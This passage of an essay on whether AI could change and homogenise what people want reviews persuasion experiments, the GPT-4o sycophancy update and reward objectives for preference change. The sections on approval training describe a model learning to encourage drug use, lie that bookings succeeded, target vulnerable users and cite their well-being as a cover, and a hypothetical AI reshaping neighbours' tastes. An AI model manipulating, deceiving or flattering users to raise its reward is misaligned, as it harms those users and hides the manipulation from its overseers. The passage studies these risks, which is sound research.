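Voorhoeve imagines a man with an artist's values who rates possible lives from 0 to 1. He gives 0.8 to life as a struggling artist who keeps those values, and 0.3 to life as a successful banker with a banker's values. If he became that banker, he would give the banker's life a 1. If we judge each life by the values he would have while living it, banking scores higher, 1 to 0.8, but this ignores his present interest in what kind of person he becomes. Art scores higher, 0.8 to 0.3, if we judge both lives by his present values, but then we would still be judging a contented banker's life, years later, by standards he has given up, and calling it poor.

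Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). The overall value of an option is a weighted sum of the values that a person's past, present and future selves give it. Leave out the past for the moment, and let the present artist have weight w and the future self have weight 1 − w. Then

staying an artist = 0.8w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8

becoming a banker = 0.3w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 − 0.7w

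Becoming a banker is better if w is below 2/7, or about 29%. If the selves of different years all have equal weight, three future years as a banker outweigh one present year as an artist. Counting past selves makes the change harder to justify. If the man has also been an artist for the previous ten years, and those years have the same weight, it takes 28 years as a banker to outweigh all eleven.

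An aggregate like this would therefore restrain a happiness maximiser that looked only a few years ahead, especially with older people, but it would not stop one that looked much further ahead. Voorhoeve had already objected to this general kind of averaging because it can also give past selves too much influence. If someone has had an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten, the average might count him as better off taking evening classes in art appreciation, even though he now sees no value in them.

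In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules challenges the idea that future approval should count in favour of a change. He adapts an example in which the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines being married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of it and read science happily for the rest of his life. His lifetime well-being would be higher, and he would be glad he had taken it. But if he refuses, he never forms the attitudes that would have made him glad, so nobody is left with those attitudes unsatisfied. Taking the pill, however, would mean giving up attachments he actually has.

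This asymmetry is a good reason to distrust the promise that people will be glad afterwards. But St. Jules applies the same reasoning to new people and concludes that we have no reason to create happy people for their own sake, which many find hard to accept. Arneson himself thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend. If old and new wants are too different to compare, we have no reason to welcome what the AI did to the neighbours or to prevent it for their sake.

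Gradual change can hide a disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves. The neighbour who wanted volume 8 might not mind becoming someone who wants 7, and a year later might not mind becoming someone who wants 6. The neighbour could approve of each step but would have refused the whole change at the start. This hardly matters with music, but it would matter more if the steps led away from a religion or a marriage.

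### Variety as an end and as a means

Most of these objections concern what happened to each neighbour, and would apply even if the AI had changed only one person. A separate objection is that a population with uniform wants is worse simply because it is uniform. One test is to compare two streets that both score 60. On one, everyone wants volume 4 and the speakers provide it. On the other, the neighbours want 0, 4 and 8, and headphones give each of them what they want. People on both streets came by their tastes in the same ordinary way, and the difference between the streets will never affect anyone's life. Anyone who still thinks the varied street is better believes that variety has final value, meaning value for its own sake.

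Utilitarians disagree that variety is valuable for its own sake, since nobody on the varied street is better off. Someone could value it that way but give it so little weight that it only breaks ties. Giving it much more weight is harder to defend. With shared speakers, the varied street scores only 28, and preserving its variety for its own sake would mean asking two neighbours to put up with worse evenings for a pattern that neither of them may care about.

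Variety can also be useful. Mill wanted people to try different "experiments of living" so that others could see which ways of life were worth copying. If everyone wants the same life, nobody tests the alternatives, and a shared mistake may go unnoticed. But these benefits of variety would eventually make people happier, so a maximiser that understood them and planned far enough ahead would have a reason to preserve some variety. The usefulness of variety is therefore an objection to a short-sighted or ignorant AI, not to the goal of maximising happiness.

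People who argue that diverse groups are wiser often cite the diversity prediction theorem, which Scott Page, a social scientist, popularised in *The Difference* (2007). It applies when several people estimate the same number:

(average estimate − true value)² = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 14. Each is wrong by 4, so the average squared error is 16. The average guess is 10 and each guess is 4 away from it, so the diversity is also 16. The group's squared error is 16 − 16 = 0, because the two mistakes cancel out. If both had guessed 14, the average squared error would still have been 16, but the diversity would have been 0 and the group's squared error 16.

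The theorem doesn't show that more diversity always helps. If the two people had guessed 2 and 18, both the diversity and the average squared error would have risen to 64, and the group would have done no better than with 6 and 14. If both had guessed 10, there would have been no diversity and no error.

More importantly, the theorem is about predictions, not wants. The neighbours' ideal volumes of 0, 4 and 8 were never estimates of a correct volume, so there is no error to increase when they all come to want 4. Different wants might still lead people to make different predictions, since a sailor pays attention to the wind and a gardener to the soil. But that is a separate claim about psychology, and three people who like the same music at the same volume can still disagree about tomorrow's weather.

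## What experiments and deployed systems show about shifted and converging values

For anything like the imaginary street with shared music to happen, an AI would have to change what people want, the changes would have to last, and they would have to make people's wants more alike. Researchers have good experimental evidence that AI can change people's judgements, some evidence about how long the changes last, and very little about whether people become more alike. Most studies measured opinions, moral judgements or general values, which affect what people want but are not the same thing.

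### Can AI change what people value?

The largest of these experiments was about political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, then rated it again. Half of these conversations lasted less than 14 minutes.

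The AI moved people about 14 points towards the policy, compared with participants who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. Ordinary people recruited online managed 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did.

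People can change their opinion of a policy without changing what they want. Someone who hears that a policy would save lives may start to support it because they already wanted to save lives. If the AI persuades mainly by supplying claims, true or false, it may change which policy seems best to people without changing how they rank outcomes. In a later experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. It did this by explaining what donations achieve, so here too it may have appealed to a concern that people already had, in this case for children.

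Moral judgements are closer to values. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One reasoned from moral rules and the other from consequences. The researchers had 124 people judge twenty moral dilemmas, discuss them all with one of the chatbots a week later, and judge them again. They used each person's answers to estimate separately how strongly that person tended to follow rules and to weigh consequences. People who talked with the rule-based chatbot came to follow rules more, while their concern for consequences did not measurably change. The other chatbot increased people's concern for consequences and barely changed how much they followed rules.

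Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Ratings moved in the intended direction in both cases. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed non-moral matters, which suggests that they did not notice its influence.

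### A chatbot that takes no side

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI which way to push. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether people's values would move even if the AI took no side. They gave 200 adults in the United States three real dilemmas that people had posted online, each of which set personal interests against ties to other people. In one, someone must decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner likes living. In another, an 18-year-old wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away from his family, who rely on his rent and his care for a younger sibling.

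Participants took the dilemmas one at a time, writing advice for the person concerned and then filling in a values questionnaire. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. Before writing about the second, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, fifty with each. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and never to argue for a value or recommend a decision. The other fifty participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

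The questionnaire was a standard one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It describes 57 people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each is like them. Rahman and colleagues split it into three sets of 19 descriptions, so that nobody saw the same description twice. They grouped the answers into openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power, conservation (CO), which covers tradition and security, and self-transcendence (ST), which covers concern for others. They also subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, because someone who gives everything a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives everything a 3. The main measure was

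personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

where the weights are the numbers of descriptions in each group. A score of zero means that someone gives personal and social values equal weight.

All four groups began slightly on the social side, and the three chatbot groups had crossed to the personal side after their conversations. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. Most of the change came from self-enhancement. Participants rated their own success higher but did not report caring much less about other people. How much they liked the chatbot did not predict how far they moved.

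Rahman and colleagues point out that earlier audits found the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations in the output of commercial AI models, and that personal focus fits this pattern. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and the chatbots could raise points that the text left out. Participants might have moved the same way if they had spent those minutes discussing the problem with a friend.

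### How long the changes last

By the third dilemma, the shift towards personal focus had almost vanished. The differences from the comparison group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Other experiments found changes that lasted longer.

| Study | What the AI did | Effect soon after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Helped people think without taking a side | 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale | About zero at the next task |
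| Teng and colleagues | Argued for stricter judgements | 1.25 points on a nine-point scale | 1.48 points after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Argued for more lenient judgements | 0.39 points | 0.53 points after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Reasoned from rules with one group and consequences with the other | Groups 0.90 standard deviations apart on rules, 0.98 on consequences | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
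| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a policy | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers tested people. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts or dilemmas each time, as did Lyu and colleagues, so participants could have remembered their last answers and repeated them. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, which is a harder test of whether a change carries over to other decisions. The changes Teng and colleagues found may also have been narrow. Their chatbot had a small overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish wrongdoers that had disappeared two weeks later.

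The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is the most informative about how long persuasion lasts. In September 2026 they contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people rated the same policies. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating to charity.

These effects followed a single conversation on each topic, whereas people may talk to an assistant every day. The experiments don't show that the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they did, ten conversations that each left a shift of 1.9 points would produce a total of 19 points, more than the immediate effect of one conversation. But the tenth conversation about a policy might have much less effect than the first, because the person has already heard the arguments.

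### Moving together without becoming alike

Rahman and colleagues also measured how spread out people's values were, because a permanent change that moved everyone by the same amount would be drift, not homogenisation. They treated each person's four value scores as a profile and calculated its distance from the average profile of the other people in the same group.

Right after the conversations, the change in spread was not statistically significant in any chatbot group. By the third dilemma, spread had fallen by 8% to 22% in the chatbot groups and risen by 11.5% in the comparison group. The difference from the comparison group was statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude. Part of the difference came from the comparison group becoming more varied.

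The researchers then separated the direction of each profile from its magnitude. Direction reflects which values a person puts above others, and magnitude reflects how strongly. Suppose Ana scores personal values at +1.5 and social values at −1.5, Ben scores them at +0.5 and −0.5, and Cleo scores them at −1 and +1. Ana and Ben have the same direction but different magnitudes. If Ana's and Ben's scores both moved to +1 and −1, all three magnitudes would be equal, but Cleo would still put social values first.

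This is roughly what happened in the experiment. By the third dilemma, the spread in magnitude had fallen by 39% of its original size, relative to the comparison group. The spread in direction had fallen by only 5%, which could easily be chance, and it was slightly larger just after the conversations than before them. People came to differ less in how strongly they held their priorities, but the researchers found no sign that the priorities themselves were becoming more alike.

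However, the study had only fifty people in each group, so it could have missed substantial changes. For a single chatbot, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change in overall spread only if the change was at least about a quarter of the original spread. To have the same chance of detecting a change in direction, measured as an angle on Schwartz's circular map of values, it needed a change of about 23 degrees, and the observed change was 5 degrees.

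A much smaller effect could matter over time. If each conversation reduced the differences between people by 1%, and the reductions lasted and accumulated, 37% of the differences would remain after a hundred conversations. To detect a change of 1% instead of 25%, a study of this design would need about 625 times as many people, or 125,000 participants, because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size. Nothing in the experiment suggests that such an effect exists, and the change in average values faded within minutes, but the result is not evidence against convergence.

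In the experiments on persuasion, the researchers' instructions largely determined whether people converged. The chatbot used by Teng and colleagues pulled everybody towards the middle of the scale. If two people who rated the same act 3.2 and 7.5 had moved by the average amounts, they would have been 2.3 points apart two weeks later instead of 4.3. People who give extreme ratings often give less extreme ones the second time anyway, but the researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. The two chatbots built by Lyu and colleagues instead made groups that had started out alike diverge.

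An AI can make a population more evenly divided by arguing against each person's view. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save several others. About a third reversed their judgement after reading an AI's counterarguments. If 80 of 100 people held one view and 20 the other, and a third of each side changed their minds, the split would become 60 to 40.

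Competition between AI companies may therefore protect variety less than one might expect. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, products from three rival companies shifted people's values in nearly the same direction. Competition would protect variety more if the companies' systems influenced people in different directions, as the two moral chatbots did.

The system most like the AI on the street is one that argues for the same position with everyone, as the AI in the political experiments did on each policy. It moved people who started out fairly opposed to the policy 8.7 points further than human persuaders did, and those who started out fairly favourable 3.7 points further. Compared with the humans, it therefore brought the two groups 5 points closer together. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that supporters may simply have had less room to move. Most of this narrowing presumably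 faded along with the rest of the effect.

### Writing that becomes more alike

Experiments on writing and ideas provide clearer evidence of convergence. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which generative AI made short stories more creative but substantially more similar to one another. Barrett Anderson and colleagues reported homogenisation in creative ideas the same year. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha in which AI suggestions shifted non-Western users' writing towards Western styles.

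People may produce similar outputs without having similar tastes, even if the homogenisation spiral described earlier makes those outputs more uniform. They may even use suggestions they disagree with, as Bhat and colleagues found in a study that *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* also cites.

What people write can affect what they think. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people who wrote with the help of a biased language model expressed more of its opinions and shifted their own views towards them. If people begin to write similar things, their values could therefore converge later, at least where they adopt the opinions they write.

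In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants' advice did not become detectably more alike, even though the chatbots gave different participants very similar replies. On a scale where identical texts score 1, replies from the same chatbot to different people about the same dilemma scored 0.88 to 0.90, while participants' own messages scored 0.49 to 0.56. People did borrow from the AI, since their advice resembled their own conversation more closely than it resembled another participant's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. But they had to type the advice themselves because the researchers had disabled pasting. If participants had been able to paste the chatbots' replies, their advice might well have converged.

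### Rewarding an AI for approval

In these experiments, researchers asked an AI to persuade people or put it in a conversation with them. A happiness maximiser would have to find out for itself that influencing people raises its score. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could produce such behaviour. The researchers started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies positively or negatively, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it to produce more of the replies that earned high ratings.

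The model learned harmful behaviour in all four situations tested. It learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to agree with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views. When a booking system failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead.

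Little of this is preference change. False claims about bookings mislead users about the world, and flattery reinforces what they already want. If anything, an AI that agrees with everyone's politics would tend to preserve or exaggerate their differences. The smoking case is the closest to that of Alice and Bob. Simulated users who smoked had a good experience, which raised their ratings later in the conversation, so the model gained by first influencing them to smoke. Williams and colleagues admit that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

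The model also learned to treat people differently. In one test, where only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it recognised those users and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. Among a million users, 2% would be 20,000 people, but an average over all users would barely reveal the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it too. An AI that learned to influence people this way would tailor its influence to each person's weaknesses, which would not necessarily make people more alike.

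The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training made little difference, even when it supplied up to three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking case, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling, which is harder to detect and comes closer to changing what they want.

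When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrives at its answer, but the result suggests that developers could not rely on an AI's stated concern for users' happiness to tell whether it was manipulating those users.

### The GPT-4o update

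On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

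Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But it did well in most formal tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

This is good evidence that a system can score well on approval while behaving in ways its developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about what approval training does by itself, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. In its accounts, OpenAI describes how the model behaved but does not claim that it changed anyone's values. A few days of flattery probably changed few people's values for long, and a flattering model encourages different people in different directions.

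OpenAI's remedies could also affect how uniform people's wants become. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It planned to let users choose between several default personalities, which could weaken the pull towards any one of them. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that pleases people at first but later disappoints them. But as with YouTube's longer planning horizons, this could reward slower kinds of influence.

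*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from later systems by comparing users' ratings of different kinds of conversation with Anthropic's Claude models. Conversations that appeared to have distorted a user's view of reality received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Those that appeared to have distorted a user's value judgements or actions received a much lower share. Taken at face value, this suggests that training on approval would encourage an AI to mislead people but discourage it from changing their values.

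However, the researchers often identified distorted values and actions by signs that the user regretted them, which helps explain the low ratings. Someone like Alice, who is satisfied with her new diet, would show no regret. The low ratings therefore apply mainly to influence that people come to resent, whereas a successful happiness maximiser would leave people pleased with how it had changed them.

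*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports the two effects in its title. If flattery makes people in general less inclined to help others, it could shift a whole population in one direction, even though the AI agrees with each person about something different. *SPINE* (2026) measures how models behave when users keep pressing them over many turns, which is closer to ordinary use than a single question. However, a model that gives in to users isn't necessarily changing what they want.

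### Years of influence on a whole population

No experiment described here tested an AI that plans years ahead to maximise the welfare of a population. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers chose which way to persuade people. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the AI had no target. Williams and colleagues did train their model on a score, but the score came from one simulated user at a time, in conversations of one or two steps. The model therefore could not raise its score by making different people's wants fit together, which is how the AI on the street raised its total.

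Williams and colleagues also trained their model over conversations of up to ten steps, and this did not make it much more harmful. They attribute this to their training method, which became unstable over longer conversations. So the result is not evidence that an AI that plans further ahead would be safer.

A simulation could come closer to the AI on the street if researchers gave an AI control of something many simulated people share and let it plan over hundreds of steps. They could then compare those people's wants with the wants of simulated people the AI had left alone. But as in the feedback models, the result would depend heavily on how easily the researchers assumed people change their minds.

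An experiment on real people would be much harder. Because people influence their neighbours, researchers would have to assign whole communities to use the AI or not, then follow them for years. Giving people an AI to find out whether it makes them all want the same things would also be difficult to justify. A more practical approach would be to repeat the same survey of values in places that adopt AI assistants at different times, and check whether the spread of answers narrows first in the places that adopted earliest.

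## Why changing the objective does not rule the outcome out

On the street with shared music, the AI brings the neighbours together because its designers score each year by what the neighbours want that year. Carroll and colleagues compared this way of scoring, the real-time objective, with seven alternatives and found fault with all eight. Each either rewards influence that people could have good reason to reject or makes the AI so cautious that it can do little for anyone. The table shows how an AI with each objective would treat two people from earlier examples: Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life.

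| Objective | Which wants score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
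| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

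A privileged objective could spare both men if the designers chose well. Of the other objectives, only the constrained objective and ParetoUD spare both, and under those two the AI does nothing.

### Whose wants should count

Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences of the person living through it, who seems the right one to judge it. An AI that maximises this reward may still overrule a preference that all of the person's possible selves share. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person's original self gives inaction 5 points and being influenced 0. The influence produces a changed self, who gives inaction 25 and being influenced 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Over ten steps, an AI that never acts scores 50, while one that influences the person at every step except the last scores 185, because the changed self gives both options higher scores. Carroll and colleagues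 think the AI should respect the shared preference. A hedonist could reply that if the scores measure pleasure, the influenced person is better off.

Final reward relies on the idea that people often judge events better in hindsight. It gives the AI even more freedom, since nobody's earlier objections count. Converting Bob becomes worthwhile from the third step under real-time reward, but from the first under final reward, because the Bob who judges is already a believer. On the street, moving the outer neighbours one unit a year scores 240 points over five years under real-time reward and 300 under final reward, because neighbours who end up wanting 4 consider even the first year's music perfect. The AI keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his old ambition is back in time for the final judgement.

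Developers already use something like final reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare finished answers from a language model, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. The raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

An AI with a myopic reward ignores everything after the next step, so it has no reason to change people's wants for a later gain. It can still influence people in ways that raise its reward immediately, such as through clickbait or, in the street example, persuasion that doesn't reduce total happiness. It is also hard to be sure that a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's system picked one video at a time based on how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session, but those predictions depended on what it would recommend afterwards. Carroll and colleagues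 show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans far ahead.

Under the natural shifts reward, the standard changes as people's preferences would have changed without the AI. If Alice would have given up her diet anyway, her assistant can eventually stop encouraging it. But the AI is not rewarded for helping people develop in ways they would not have managed alone. The AI also pushes Derek into poetry, because without it he would have kept his ambition. If neighbours would have come to want the same things by talking to each other, the reward gives the AI no incentive to prevent it.

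On the street, an AI with the constrained objective sets the music at 4 and persuades nobody, as a defender of variety would want. But almost anything useful changes people a little. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people who chose between two options often came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Even offering someone a choice could therefore break the constraint, and a tutor who had to obey it could not teach a pupil to love mathematics.

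With privileged reward, the designers pick one set of wants and score everything by it. One example is Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (2004), which would use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The objective is sound if the designers choose the right wants, but nobody can put a person into that ideal state and ask what they want. We also don't know how varied such wants would be. If better-informed people all wanted much the same things, an AI serving those wants would have little reason to provide for the variety of what people actually want.

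### Holding people to their first wants

Initial reward seems like the natural way to stop an AI from making people easier to please. In the street example, it removes any gain from moving the neighbours together. But the AI might also have to resist changes that people make for themselves.

Suppose the neighbours vote on the volume, and over ten years their tastes drift to 6, 7 and 8 for reasons unconnected with the AI. They would vote for 7, which gives a total of 58 points by their new tastes. By their original tastes, volume 7 is worth only 1 point in total and volume 4 is worth 28. The AI would therefore gain by talking them back into their old tastes, so that they voted for 4. This would protect variety, since 0, 4 and 8 are further apart than 6, 7 and 8, but it would go against the neighbours' wishes.

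Maximising the preferences a person had at the start can cause lock-in, where the AI stops those preferences from changing. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the designers recorded his preferences, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy material, and if he lost his belief, it would restore it. Learning his preferences again every year might not help, because the AI would have kept him a believer and he would ask to remain one. In the cooking game, where the real-time robot pushed its player towards onions, a robot with initial reward keeps a player who likes only plates away from them. It stops the player from delivering even one onion, although the delivery would raise the game score, because one onion would start to change the player's taste.

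Maximising initial reward also fails to prevent the AI from changing people. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the AI encourages him to become one. Living as a poet makes him dislike it, and in the researchers' figures he then scores each further step at −10, for a total of −1,000 after a hundred steps. The AI continues because each step still scores highly by his original ambition. The researchers point out that one could construct cases in which the person's later unhappiness is as great as you like.

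The AI could change Derek's wants without gaining from the change, because the change can be a side effect of what it pursues. The same could happen to a whole population. A hundred people with different interests might all want a well-paid job more than they want to keep those interests. If the training for the best-paid job leaves everyone caring about little except work, an AI that serves their original wants will send them all through it, and they will come out much more alike.

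### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow some influence without having to decide which kinds are legitimate. A policy must first be unambiguously desirable:

expected total by θ under the policy ≥ expected total by θ under inaction, for every θ the person could come to have

Each θ is a possible version of the person, with its own way of scoring events. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy scores higher with at least one version and lower with none.

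The changed objective can still allow an AI to influence what someone wants. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI is allowed to persuade Taylor to take up either career. With Bob, the AI must do nothing, because natural Bob would veto any policy that ever shows him the material.

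Doing nothing always passes the test, and is often the only option that does. Suppose one neighbour wants to hear music at volume 8, but their private speaker plays at 2 unless the AI adjusts it. If the AI can't influence tastes, the test allows it to turn the music up. If it could persuade the neighbour to want 2, one of the neighbour's possible selves wants 2 and would veto any other volume. The more persuasive the AI is, the more possible selves have a veto, so the objective becomes less useful as AI becomes more powerful.

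Kanwal and Tran likewise expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They argue that being robust to every possible preference makes alignment trivial unless someone also decides how to evaluate changes in preference.

The veto is not completely safe either. Under real-time reward, Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants two, was safe from scares about dehydration. Under ParetoUD, the AI may frighten him into aiming for three, since he will then drink two, and every possible Charlie thinks two is better than one. The anxiety does not count against the policy, because calm Charlie's scores never include it and anxious Charlie's scores include it whatever the AI does, so it cancels out of each comparison.

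ParetoUD also doesn't prevent people from becoming alike. If a thousand people were stuck like Taylor, the AI could make half of them cooks and half teachers, or make them all cooks. Both policies pass, because the test applies to one person at a time and allows any way of breaking ties.

### When manipulation and education have the same numbers

A better formula may not be the answer, because some cases differ in ways that the numbers leave out. Suppose Diana is lying tired on the sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates the nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised, energised Diana rates the nudge 100 and being left alone −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, and the nudge changes Diana just as the conspiracy material changes Bob.

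Any rule that uses only those numbers must treat both people alike. Real-time reward and final reward would have the AI nudge Diana and convert Bob. Initial reward, natural-shifts reward, constrained reward, myopic reward and ParetoUD would have it leave them both alone. Someone who thinks the AI should help Diana exercise and keep Bob away from the conspiracy material can't get both results from any one of these rules. Designers could favour energised Diana and natural Bob, but they would have to make that judgement themselves.

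A proper description would include more than these numbers, such as the facts that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that exercise is good for people. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description leaves things out, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant for an assistant that talks about careers, politics and hobbies with millions of people. For example, a teacher who gets a reluctant child to love reading and a casino that gets a reluctant visitor to love gambling might produce the same scores. To tell them apart, we need to know how each one did it and how else it affected the person's life.

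*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on people whose moral judgements shift over time, suggests that an AI should follow the later judgement if people were learning what they prefer as they made decisions, but perhaps not if they had stopped thinking about all the information in front of them. Designers therefore have to understand what caused the change, which takes much more than a record of people's answers. The cause is especially hard to identify when it might be the AI itself.

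A measure of variety also can't show why people's wants became more alike. It could give the same figure whether everyone on a street gave up smoking after learning what it does to their lungs, or an AI talked them out of a harmless pleasure because it was expensive to provide.

### Rewarding the AI for variety

Since the happiness total takes no account of variety, one could simply add a reward for it. Take the three neighbours at 0, 4 and 8 again. Let S be their spread, the sum of their squared distances from the average, which starts at 32. With the music at the average, total happiness is 60 − S. Suppose the designers add a bonus of λ points for each unit of spread. The score becomes

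score = 60 − S + λS = 60 − (1 − λ)S

If λ is 0.5, the score starts at 44 and rises to 60 as S falls to zero. The bonus halves the AI's gain from convergence, but everybody still ends up wanting 4 if persuasion itself doesn't reduce the score.

If λ is 2, the score is 60 + S, and the AI gains by moving people's tastes further apart. On a scale from 0 to 10, the spread is largest when two neighbours are at one end and the third is at the other. The AI could persuade the middle neighbour to want silence and the loudest one to want 10. The spread would be about 66.7 and the score about 126.7, but total happiness would fall from 28 to about −6.7. The street would have only two different tastes instead of three.

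λ = 1 is the only value at which the AI has no reason to push people either way. Even then, it is indifferent to people's existing tastes and won't protect them. Any small advantage of one taste over another, such as cheaper speakers for quiet music, would be enough reason to push people towards it.

A more careful designer could use λ = 2 but stop increasing the bonus once the spread S reaches its original 32. The score is then highest when S is 32. This preserves the amount of variety but doesn't protect anyone's own wants. The spread would still be 32 if the silence-lover and the neighbour who wants 8 swapped tastes, or if two neighbours wanted 0 and the third wanted about 6.9.

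Counting distinct tastes instead would avoid the two camps, but neighbours who wanted 3.99, 4 and 4.01 would count as having three distinct tastes and still be almost perfectly happy. The designers could require bigger gaps, but then the AI could assign differences that don't matter to people, such as a different favourite colour for each person, and leave everyone with the same religion, politics and ambitions. To rule this out, someone would have to decide in advance which differences are important and how the AI may bring them about. If variety matters because people should work out their own lives, differences that an AI assigns are of little use.

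We have little evidence on how such rewards work in practice. Developers of recommender systems often rearrange results to make each user's list more varied, but Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that no one had studied how this affects the systems' ability to influence people. More varied lists could make users more alike if everyone received the same mix.

### Penalising the AI for changing people

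Instead of rewarding variety, designers could penalise change. Suppose that each year the AI loses μ points for every squared unit between a neighbour's present taste and their taste at the start. Each outer neighbour begins 4 units from the middle, and the AI chooses the distance d that minimises

d² + μ(4 − d)²

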